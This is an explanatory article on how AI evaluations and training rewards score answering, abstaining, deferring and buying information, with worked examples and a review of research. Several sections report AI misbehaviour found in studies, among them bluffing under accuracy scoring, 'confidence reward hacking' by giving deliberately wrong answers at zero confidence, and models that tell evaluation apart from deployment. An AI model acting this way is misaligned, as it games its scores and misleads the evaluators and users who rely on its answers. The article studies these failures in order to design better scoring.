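# Evaluations that charge for information and give credit for abstaining

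## What is being scored, and what would count as honest uncertainty

An evaluation of an AI system is a set of questions or tasks together with a rule that turns the system's responses into points. Most such rules give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a wrong answer and an "I don't know" earn the same. In a smaller group of evaluations, the system loses points for wrong answers and for looking something up or asking for help, and it can score well by declining to answer. Developers also use rules of this kind as rewards in training, hoping that a system that loses points for its errors will learn to show its uncertainty honestly. The system might instead find some new way of earning points, or learn to decline whenever the prompt mentions declining.

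A test-taker in these evaluations, whether a person, an animal or a language model (a program trained to produce text), has up to four options. It can answer, abstain (decline to answer) or defer (hand the question to a person or another system). It can also get information that the evaluation charges for, such as the result of a web search or a medical test, and then choose again.

Scoring varies by test, but one convention covers most cases. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, the error penalty. Buying information deducts a charge from whatever the next move earns. Handing the question to a helper earns what the helper's answer earns, minus any fee. These moves can overlap. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, for example, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told models to output the number 5 if they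 wanted advice from an all-knowing "oracle", and counted every 5 as an abstention.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

With L set to 0, the convention above becomes plain accuracy, and the best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Abstaining always scores 0. One of the finitely many plausible answers must be right, so whatever the test-taker believes, at least one answer has some chance of being right and therefore an expected score above 0. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses birthdays as the example. A model that has no information about someone's birthday but names a date anyway has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over a thousand such questions, it can expect almost three points, and it loses none for the 997 or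 so wrong dates.

Developers choose models and training methods by their scores, and most widely used benchmarks score by accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. Model A correctly signals when it is uncertain, while Model B always guesses when unsure and so scores higher on accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini does better. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, GPT-5-mini does better, with −4.8 points per hundred questions against −56.2. Both scores are below the always-abstain baseline, the score of a system that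 never answers, which is 0.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers can change which behaviour scores best. Suppose a system takes a ten-question test and has a 0.95 chance of being right on four of the questions, 0.6 on three and 0.2 on the last three. If it answers all ten, it can expect 6.2 right answers and 3.8 wrong ones. With one point per right answer and a penalty of 3 per error, its expected score is 6.2 − 3 × 3.8 = −5.2.

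| Questions answered | Expected score, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 6.2 | 2.4 | −5.2 |
| Best seven | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Best four | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system's chance of answering each question correctly is the same in every column, but a higher penalty for errors can make the weaker questions not worth answering. Answering a question with a 0.6 chance of being right adds 0.2 points on average when the penalty is 1, and loses 0.6 when it is 3. Answering beats abstaining when the probability of being right is above the break-even threshold t = L/(1+L), where L is the penalty. This threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.75 for a penalty of 3.

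No single penalty suits every question. As Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. They propose "open rubric" questions, which state in the prompt how errors and abstentions are scored, so that the test-taker can adjust how cautiously it answers.

### Calibration and coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. In the example, expected accuracy on the answered questions rises from 62% at 100% coverage to 80% at 70% coverage and 95% at 40% coverage. Answering only when confidence is high enough is called selective prediction.

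Calibration is agreement between how confident a forecaster or model is and how often it is right. The standard example, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, is a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

A calibrated system can still be useless at choosing what to answer. Suppose the system in the example stated 62% confidence on every one of the ten questions. It would be perfectly calibrated, since 6.2 of its ten answers are expected to be right, but its confidence would not show which answers were more likely to be right. With a penalty of 1, it would answer all ten and expect 2.4 points, where 4.2 were available. With a penalty of 3, it would answer none and score 0, where 3.2 were available. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that is always wrong and always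 states 0% confidence, which has no calibration error at all. Good abstention therefore also needs confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination.

### How the same scoring enters training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a reward rule scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that higher-scoring responses become more likely. When answers can be checked, as in mathematics, the rule can be a short program that compares the final answer with the known one. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way. For each question, the company sampled 16 responses. Each response's "advantage" was its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more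 likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right, 10 are wrong and 2 say "I don't know". If only right answers earn a point, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and every other response has −0.58, so training discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the group's mean falls to −0.375. The two abstentions score 0, which is above the mean, so training makes them more likely.

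*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) explains that when all the responses to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. An accuracy reward therefore doesn't train the model to abstain on questions it always gets wrong.

These effects appear in trained models. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) argues that right-or-wrong rewards often worsen calibration because they don't penalize guessing. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on competition mathematics, rewarding correct solutions, and found that this training could cut refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. Afterwards, no model declined more than 16% of the questions in any of three sets of unanswerable test questions, even though every training prompt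 had invited the reply "I don't know".

### Honest, strategic and habitual abstention

A system shows honest uncertainty when its decisions and reports follow its own probability of being right. For decisions, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) defines a threshold-compliant system as one that answers if and only if that probability exceeds the stated threshold. The confidence that a system reports should equal the same probability.

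A system can be honest in this sense even if its information is poor. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to answers that turn out to be right half the time, it will lose points, but it is honest as long as it reports 0.9 and acts on it. An honest system can also guess. When the question states that errors carry no penalty, a guess follows from both the system's probability and the scoring rule.

Strategic behaviour raises a system's score by misrepresenting how likely the system thinks its best attempt is to be right. The familiar case is bluffing, as when a system gives an exact date without qualification though it puts its chance of being right at 1 in 365. Scores that reward good confidence reports make less familiar cases possible. For example, a training reward might consist only of a penalty equal to the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).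 A real attempt at a question with a 0.3 chance of success would then receive an average penalty of 0.21, even with honest confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would receive none. That confidence is accurate for the answer given, but the answer misleads because it passes for the system's best attempt.

This is confidence reward hacking, and it happens in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that, compared with training for accuracy alone, badly designed rewards caused it selectively, lowering accuracy mainly on the harder questions. "Strategic" here means only that training has made the higher-reward response more frequent, not that the model has a plan.

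The third case is a learned habit of declining to answer that depends on neither belief nor stakes. Moon has the clearest example, from 12 checkpoints (saved stages of training) of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts stated a threshold, and some also included a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points, so the 91% rate alone would give a misleading impression of caution.

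Other wordings also have large effects. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), abstention rose by 41 points in the open model gpt-oss when the user insisted on a claim and the evidence was neutral. It fell by 32 points in Google's Gemma when an earlier assistant turn was confident. Part of the rise in gpt-oss may be an artefact, because the insistent user asked the model to confirm the claim and the study counted "I can't confirm that" as an abstention.

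### Observations that tell them apart

The abstention rate alone cannot separate the three. Other observations help, and each has a gap that another can partly fill.

The most direct test is to change the stakes and leave the rest of the prompt alone. An honest system declines more often as the penalty for errors rises, while a system acting out of habit declines at the same rate. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found that models kept answering almost everything. At a penalty of 100, answering improves the expected score only when the model is more than 99% certain, so this also looks like habit, in this case a habit of answering. A strategic system also responds to stakes, often very well, so a good result on this test rules out little besides habit.

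Consistency across thresholds is a stricter test of the same thing. Moon derives two requirements for a system whose beliefs do not depend on the threshold: as the threshold rises, the share of questions it answers must not rise, and it must not answer any question it declined at a lower threshold. Without the "I abstain" line, individual checkpoints made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of questions. A system that declines every question meets both requirements, so passing is weaker evidence than failing.

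Wang and colleagues check a model's decisions against its own stated confidence, counting how often it answers or abstains as that confidence and the penalty would dictate. They warn that the stated number may not be the model's real belief, and there is some later evidence for this. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer and rate their confidence, and only afterwards asked whether to show the answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted that choice considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. So a model's stated confidence and decisions can agree because both reflect its readiness to stand by an answer, even if that readiness is only loosely related to whether the answer is right.

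Another approach tests whether the system could have answered the questions it declined. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) runs a second pass in which the model must answer every question it refused in the first. The paper uses both passes to estimate a "Refusal Index", the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. A prompt that urges caution can raise the refusal rate without improving that correlation. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) instead includes two versions of each multiple-choice question in the test, one with the right option and one with a wrong option in its place. It counts declining the first version and answering the second as separate mistakes.

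An honest test-taker can decline questions it would have got right. With a penalty of 3, the one in the ten-question example declines six questions and would have got 2.4 of them right. Abstention should be judged by whether accuracy on the declined questions is below the break-even threshold and well below accuracy on the answered ones. GPT-5-mini does well by the second measure. When Kalai and colleagues told it that errors carried no penalty, it answered nearly everything and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's. Assuming its results on the questions it had answered before stayed the same, it got about one in eleven of the previously declined questions right, compared with more than four in ten of those it had chosen to answer.

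The most direct evidence of strategic caution is whether a system remains cautious when it isn't being scored. A system whose caution depends on points has no incentive to stay cautious in ordinary use. Tests assume that behaviour carries over to deployment, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it examined internally distinguish evaluation from deployment. This means they could behave differently in the two settings, but it doesn't show that they do. Comparing the settings is also difficult because users rarely state a threshold and there is no correct abstention rate. A fairer check is whether the system still expresses doubt about the same questions.

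Finally, researchers can look inside the model for the signal that drives the choice to answer or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues showed that GPT-4o's confidence, measured before abstaining was an option, predicted its later abstentions. The effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or surface features of the wording. They then added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" pattern to the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as it processed each question. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest low-confidence pattern to 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence pattern.

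This is good evidence against pure habit, at least for that model and prompt. But the researchers built the pattern from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstain option, so some of what they injected may have been willingness to abstain. The internal state also predicted poorly whether Gemma's answers were right, separating right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.59, where chance gives 0.5.

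## Theory: when answering, abstaining or handing over scores best

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for abstaining in two papers on pattern recognition, in 1957 and 1970. In the first, he studied when a character-recognition machine should reject a character instead of naming its best guess. The same rule applies to a language model taking a test that penalizes errors.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a system's best answer to a question has a probability p of being right. Answering earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

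p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L.

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better when (1 + L)p > L, or equivalently when p is above the break-even threshold t = L/(1 + L). When p equals t, both choices have the same expected score.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score of answering at p = 0.6 | At p = 0.8 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
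| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Kalai and colleagues used these four penalties in their open-rubric tests. The threshold rises quickly at first and then slowly. A penalty of 1 brings it to 0.5, but a threshold of 0.99 takes a penalty of 99. On a true-or-false question, a penalty of 1 or less never makes abstaining the better choice, because the likelier option has at least a 0.5 chance of being right.

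Chow worked with costs instead of points. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) sets out a version in which rejecting a case has a fixed cost. The system should find the answer with the lowest expected cost and reject the case if that answer costs more than rejection. If an error costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing, the points used here correspond to a rejection cost of 1/(1+L), or 1 − t, so a penalty of 3 becomes a rejection cost of 0.25. If the system's probabilities are correct, every answer it gives then has at most a 25% chance of being wrong. The rejection cost therefore also sets a ceiling on the error rate, as El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) note in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*.

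*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule requires only determining whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not estimating it precisely. If the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

### Rewarding abstention instead of penalizing errors

Some tests give partial credit for abstaining and take nothing away for errors. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. The expected score of answering is p, the probability of being right, so answering is better when p is above t. Kalai and colleagues put this version in their prompts because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a system should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

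The two versions give the same incentives. Subtracting t from all three scores leaves 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for a wrong answer. Dividing by 1 − t then gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which equals −L. Subtracting the same number from every score, or dividing every score by the same positive number, cannot change which choice has the highest expected score.

The totals can look very different, though. In the ten-question example of the previous section, a system that answered everything at a penalty of 3 expected −5.2 points, or −0.52 per question. With a reward of 0.75 for abstaining and no penalty, the same behaviour earns 0.62 per question, which is less than the 0.75 earned by a system that never answers. Moon gives the gain over always abstaining on this scale as coverage × (accuracy − t). Answering only the best four questions gains 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.75), or 0.08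 per question. At a threshold of 0.9, even a system that is always right can gain only 0.1 per question.

The choice of scale matters more when a test adds up questions with different thresholds. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer scores 9 points lower than abstaining on the penalty scale and 0.9 lower on the reward scale. At a threshold of 0.5, the differences are 1 and 0.5. Questions with high thresholds therefore dominate the total on the penalty scale, and the two scales could rank two systems differently even though the best decision on each question is the same under both.

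### Risk and coverage

Developers often cannot assign a numerical penalty to an error. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of setting penalties for an autopilot that disengages itself. An alternative is to describe a system by its coverage and its "risk", which here means the error rate on the questions it answers.

El-Yaniv and Wiener treat such a system as two parts, a classifier that produces an answer and a selection function that decides whether to release it. The selection function usually compares a confidence score with a cutoff. Raising the cutoff lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if answers with higher confidence scores are more likely to be correct. The risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage. In the ten-question example, the risk is 5% at 40% coverage, 20% at 70% and 38% at 100%.

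The rejection cost determines which point on this curve is best. In Chow's units, the average penalty per question is the rejection cost times the share of questions declined, plus the risk times the share answered. At a rejection cost of 0.25, the penalty is 0.17 for answering four questions, 0.215 for seven, 0.38 for ten and 0.25 for none. Answering four gives the lowest penalty, which agrees with the points calculated earlier.

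El-Yaniv and Wiener describe two other ways to choose the point. A developer can cap the risk and have the system answer as many questions as possible, or fix the coverage and minimize the risk. Fixing the coverage makes sense when a human expert with limited time must handle every question the system declines. Franc and colleagues proved that a set penalty for declining, a cap on risk and a fixed coverage all lead to the same kind of strategy, in which the system gives its best answer when the chance of error is below some cutoff and declines when it is above. The system may have to choose at random in cases exactly at the cutoff to meet the target risk or coverage.

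A confidence score therefore only has to put the questions in the right order. Geifman and El-Yaniv relied on this when they added a reject option to image classifiers. They used the largest output of the network's final layer as the confidence score. These outputs sum to 1 but need not be accurate probabilities. Their procedure sorts labelled images by confidence and searches for the cutoff that lets the network answer the most images while keeping a statistical upper bound on its error rate below a target. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network was right 93.5% of the time when it answered everything. With a target of 1% error, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The target held with a probability of at least 99.9%, assuming new images come from the same source as the labelled ones.

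El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied learning when no error is acceptable, which corresponds to a threshold of 1. They assumed that one rule in a known set of candidates classifies every case correctly. A learner that keeps all the candidates that fit its training examples, and answers only when they agree, is never wrong. If the set of candidates is finite, the learner's guaranteed coverage approaches 100% as the examples accumulate. There is no such guarantee in general for an infinite set, and for some problems the learner has to decline every case.

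### What the area under the curve leaves out

To compare systems without choosing a cutoff, researchers often average the risk over all levels of coverage. This average is the area under the risk-coverage curve, and lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected risk if someone picks the coverage uniformly at random. In the ten-question example it is about 0.17. If the system ranked the questions at random, the expected area would be 0.38, the error rate for answering everything.

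The area depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their values. Suppose the system states 0.99, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three groups of questions, where the true chances are 0.95, 0.6 and 0.2. The order is the same, so the area is too. But with a penalty of 3, the system answers all ten questions and its expected score is −5.2, while a system that stated the true chances would answer four and have an expected score of 3.2. Developers with labelled data can correct this by choosing the cutoff themselves, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did. That doesn't work for an open-rubric question, because the system has to compare the stated threshold with its own probability.

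Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that the area also gives too much weight to confident errors. With ten questions ranked by confidence, an error on the first adds 0.29 to the area, while an error on the last adds 0.01. A confident error should count for more because it gets past almost any cutoff, but a factor of 29 is hard to justify. Their alternative averages, across cutoffs, the share of *all* questions that the system answers wrongly, which reduces the factor to ten. Switching to it changed the ranking of confidence methods on five of the six datasets they tried.

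Their measure of risk also converts directly to points, because the score per question at any one cutoff is the coverage minus (1 + L) times the share of all questions answered wrongly. Answering the best four questions at a penalty of 3 therefore scores 0.4 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.32. But an average over cutoffs cannot show whether a system will choose a good cutoff, and Traub and colleagues likewise separate comparing methods from evaluating a system at the cutoff it will use.

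### Handing the question to a helper

So far, a declined question earns 0 and nobody answers it, but in a hospital or a court, somebody still has to decide. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced "learning to defer", training a system to account for how good its helper is. They showed that ordinary abstention is the special case in which the helper does equally well on every question.

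Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is often wrong about the non-pigmented kind. An ordinary abstention rule would have it pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Likewise, if a helper is biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should hand over fewer of that group's cases.

When only accuracy counts, the rule is simple. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the system should defer whenever the helper is at least as likely to be right. They note that a fee for the helper is easy to add. With an error penalty L, a helper who is right with probability q and a fee f, deferring is worth

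q − L(1 − q) − f.

Setting this equal to the value of answering shows that answering beats deferring when p is above q − f/(1+L).

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, a helper who is right 90% of the time and a fee of 0.1, deferring scores 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 on average. Answering with probability p of being right scores 4p − 3, which exceeds 0.5 only when p is above 0.875. Abstaining scores 0, which is less than deferring, so the system should never abstain. If p is 0.8, the system should defer, although it should answer if abstaining were the only alternative.

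In the ten-question example, the system would answer the four questions at 0.95 and hand over the other six, raising its expected score from 3.2 to 6.2. If the fee rose above 0.6, handing over a question would have a negative expected score, and the system would return to answering above 0.75 and abstaining below.

The helper's average accuracy can be a poor guide to when to defer. Suppose the helper's 90% average comes from 98% accuracy on routine questions, which make up five-sixths of the total, and 50% on unusual ones. Deferring a routine question scores 0.82 points on average, so the system should answer it only if its confidence is above 0.955. Deferring an unusual question loses 1.1 points on average, so the system should answer if its confidence is above 0.75 and otherwise abstain. A system that knew only the average would defer many unusual questions, even though the helper is little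 use on them.

Mozannar and Sontag show that training a model separately from its deferral rule can fail when the model is too simple to fit all the data. In the separate approach, a developer trains the model for accuracy, estimates the helper's accuracy, and sends each case to whichever is likelier to be right. Suppose the data fall into two groups and the helper classifies the larger one perfectly. A straight-line classifier trained on all the data will probably classify neither group well. If it learns together with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the helper. Mozannar and Sontag's training method adds a "defer" output to an ordinary classifier and needs only samples of the helper's decisions. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews later work that extends such methods to several helpers and to tasks where the answer is a number.

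In all these cases, the helper's answer is final. Paying for evidence before deciding requires a different calculation, which the next section covers.

### Scoring the stated probability

A test can also ask a system how likely its answer is to be right and score that number. Let r be the stated probability, and let the outcome be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule is *proper* if, for a system that believes the probability is p, no other report has a better expected score than r = p, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one.

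Some reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper. One example is a penalty equal to the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If a system's belief is 0.6, its expected penalty is 0.48 if it reports 0.6 but only 0.4 if it reports 1, so it scores best by exaggerating its confidence.

Squaring the gap removes this incentive. The result is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. A system with belief p that reports r expects a penalty of

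p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report r affects only the first term, which is 0 when r = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The expected penalty for the system with a belief of 0.6 is now 0.24 if it reports 0.6 and 0.4 if it reports 1.

The second term, p(1 − p), causes the confidence reward hacking described in the previous section. The reported confidence doesn't affect this term, but a system can reduce it to 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer. Properness guarantees only an incentive to report confidence honestly for whatever answer the system gives, so training rewards often add a point for a correct answer.

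### How confidence scores and abstention tests are related

Suppose a system states its confidence r in an answer and an examiner applies Chow's rule with threshold t. The examiner counts the answer if r is above t and otherwise records an abstention, which earns t. With only one threshold, the system maximizes its expected score by reporting its true confidence, but any other report on the same side of t earns the same. This score is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

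Now let the examiner average the score over every threshold from 0 to 1. The system answers at all thresholds below r, and these contribute r if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At thresholds above r it abstains, and the rewards for abstaining contribute (1 − r²)/2. If o stands for the outcome, the average is

ro + (1 − r²)/2 = ½ [1 + o − (r − o)²].

The last term in the bracket is the Brier penalty. So averaging an abstention test over all thresholds ranks reports the same way as the Brier score, and adds a reward for being right. For example, a system with 0.8 confidence averages 0.98 if its answer is right and 0.18 if it is wrong.

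The statistician Mark Schervish proved a general version in 1989, showing that every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted mixture of threshold scores. The Brier score is the mixture with equal weights. Conversely, any such mixture is proper, because an honest report is a best choice at each threshold and therefore for any weighted sum of them. Moon uses Schervish's result to relate the score at a single stated threshold to proper scoring rules, up to rescaling and a term that depends only on whether the answer is right.

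Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing which stakes matter. The Brier score puts only a tenth of its weight on thresholds above 0.9, where the penalty for an error is more than nine times the reward for a right answer, so a system could have a good Brier score and still make poor decisions there. The logarithmic score, another common proper rule, puts much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. An open-rubric test with four thresholds is a coarse mixture of the same kind, and it cannot distinguish a system whose confidence is 0.76 from one whose confidence is 0.89.

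Traub and colleagues argue against using the Brier score to judge selective prediction, because it mixes ranking quality with calibration. Their objection is sound when a developer will set the cutoff on labelled data, but weaker when the system must apply a stated threshold itself, because its decisions then also depend on calibration.

### When the rules stop being optimal

Chow's rule assumes that the system accurately estimates its probability of being right. An overconfident system can act on its own estimates and still lose points. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. They propose a separate threshold for each class of cases, which can help when a system is overconfident about some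 classes and not others.

Such corrections may not carry over to new questions. Moon converted models' judgements of their own answers into probabilities and applied the threshold outside the model. When the conversion used labelled answers to the test questions themselves, this clearly beat prompting the models with the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. Moon then fitted the conversion on trivia questions from TriviaQA and applied it to short factual questions from PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, it did worse than prompting.

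The rules also assume that the system maximizes its expected points, and training on points doesn't always produce such a system. In a contest with only one winner, the goal is to finish first instead. Suppose one question remains, the penalty is 3, and a system trails its only rival by half a point. If the rival has finished, abstaining means certain defeat, so the system should answer even with a 0.3 chance of being right, though this loses 1.8 points on average. A system that leads by two points should abstain even with a 0.9 chance, because only an error can make it lose. Neither choice shows whether the system's confidence is above the threshold in Chow's rule. Proper scoring rules also no longer guarantee that honest forecasts are the best strategy, since a forecaster who trails can gain from exaggerating. A leaderboard on which only first place matters creates some of the same pressure.

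People may also adapt to the rule, as spammers do when they rewrite messages to get past a filter. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) models people who can pay to change the features a classifier uses but not their true qualities. If the classifier favours the people most likely to deserve a positive decision, the best policy should abstain at least as much as it would without manipulation. When manipulation is costly enough, abstention can also discourage it.

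Finally, the points have to match the real harms. Kalai and colleagues warn that if they don't, an overconfident or underconfident model can outscore one that expresses its uncertainty appropriately. Even within one question, different errors often need different penalties. Suppose a system gives a 0.6 chance that a lift can carry 1,000 kg and a 0.4 chance that the limit is 800 kg. A right answer earns 1 point, understating the limit loses 0.5 and overstating it loses 20. Answering "1,000 kg" loses 7.4 points on average, while "800 kg" gains 0.1 and abstaining earns 0. So "800 kg" scores best, even though the system gives it only a 0.4 chance of being right. A reader could mistake it for the system's best estimate unless the system also explains that it is a safe lower figure.

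## Theory: what a piece of information is worth before it is bought

A doctor who cannot choose between two diagnoses can often order a test first. Chow's rule compares the current chance of being right with a threshold, so it cannot be used to decide whether the test is worth paying for. Decision theorists use the *value of information*, which is the expected best score after learning something minus the best score available now. Information is worth buying when its value is greater than its price. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the calculation in their 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, and Ronald Howard developed it further in 1966.

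### One test and two patients

Suppose a system has to choose between diagnoses A and B. A right diagnosis earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong diagnosis loses 3, so answering breaks even with abstaining when the system's probability of being right is 0.75. A test gives the right diagnosis 90% of the time, whichever disease the patient has.

For one patient, the system starts with a probability of 0.6 for A (its "prior"). Answering A would lose 0.6 points on average, so without the test it should abstain and score 0. The test will point to A with probability 0.58, which is 0.54 for the case where the patient has A plus 0.04 for the case where the patient has B. After that result, the probability of A is 0.54/0.58, or 0.93. After a result of B, the probability of B is 0.36/0.42, or 0.86. Both updated probabilities ("posteriors") are above 0.75, so the system should answer either way.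 It will be right 90% of the time and can expect 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points. The test is therefore worth 0.6 points.

For another patient, the prior for A is 0.95, and answering immediately has an expected score of 0.8. A result of A raises the probability of A to 0.994. A result of B lowers it to 0.68 and puts B at 0.32, so neither diagnosis reaches the threshold and the system abstains. With the test, the system is right with probability 0.855, wrong with probability 0.005, and otherwise abstains. Its expected score is 0.84, so the test is worth only 0.04.

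| | Prior 0.6 | Prior 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Best expected score now | 0 (abstain) | 0.8 (answer A) |
| Best expected score with the test | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| Value of the test | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| Value if only accuracy counts | 0.3 | 0 |

Under accuracy scoring, the system would guess A for the uncertain patient and be right 60% of the time, so the test adds 0.3. The test adds nothing in the confident case, because A remains the more likely diagnosis whatever the result. With the error penalty and a price of 0.1, the system should buy the test for the uncertain patient, for a net gain of 0.5, and skip it in the confident case, where buying it would lose 0.06.

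The value stays at 0.6 for any prior between 0.25 and 0.75. Above 0.75 it falls in a straight line and reaches 0 at a prior of 0.964, where even a result of B would leave A above the threshold. At a price of 0.1, the system should buy the test until its prior reaches about 0.93, compared with 0.8 if only accuracy counted. Penalizing errors therefore makes it worth checking many answers that the system already considers probable.

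### Why free information doesn't lower the expected score

Information never has negative value for a single rational decision-maker before its price is subtracted. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes the statistician L. J. Savage's reason: "the person is free to ignore the observation." In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms sets out I. J. Good's short 1967 proof and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in an unpublished manuscript in the 1920s.

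The table below illustrates the proof using the patient with a prior of 0.95. Each cell is the amount that one combination of action and test result adds to the expected score.

| Action | Result A | Result B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.84 | −0.04 | 0.80 |
| Answer B | −2.56 | −0.24 | −2.80 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A decision-maker who acts before the test must choose one row, and the best row totals 0.80. After the test, they can choose the best cell in each column, which gives 0.84 + 0 = 0.84. The best cells can never total less than the best row, because the decision-maker could choose that row in every column. They total more only if the best action depends on the result.

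This holds only on average, since the test is still wrong one time in ten, and only for a decision-maker who uses the result well. A system that trusted the test completely would diagnose B after every result of B. It would average 0.6 points on the patient it was already confident about, compared with 0.8 without the test. Free information can therefore lower the score of a language model that overreacts to it.

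Skyrms adds that the observation must not change what it measures. Lighting a match to check that it is dry, for example, uses up the match. Wheeler describes two other exceptions to Good's theorem. First, in a game, an opponent may react to what a player knows. In one example, two uninformed players score 2 each, but if one of them learns the missing fact and the other knows this, the informed player scores at most 1.5. Second, a person may hold a range of probabilities, such as 0.1 to 0.9, instead of a single number. *Can free evidence be bad?* likewise argues that Good's theorem does not extend to such beliefs under the plausible decision theories available for them.

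### Buying more than once

A system that can repeat a test has to decide after each result whether to pay to run it again. Abraham Wald devised the classic procedure in 1943, for wartime quality control. His sequential test tracks how many times more likely the results so far are under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when this ratio crosses an upper or lower boundary. With Jacob Wolfowitz, Wald later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

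In the medical example, suppose that each repeat of the test makes its own independent errors. Each A result then multiplies the ratio by 9 and each B result divides it by 9, so the ratio depends only on the difference between the number of A and B results. With a charge of 0.1 points per test and a prior of 0.6, the best policy is to keep testing until one diagnosis leads by two results, which puts the boundaries at 81 and 1/81. The system is then right 98.8% of the time after an average of 2.4 tests, and its expected score is 0.71 points after the charges. The best fixed number of tests is three, which has an expected score of 0.59 because the third test is run and charged for even when the first two agree.

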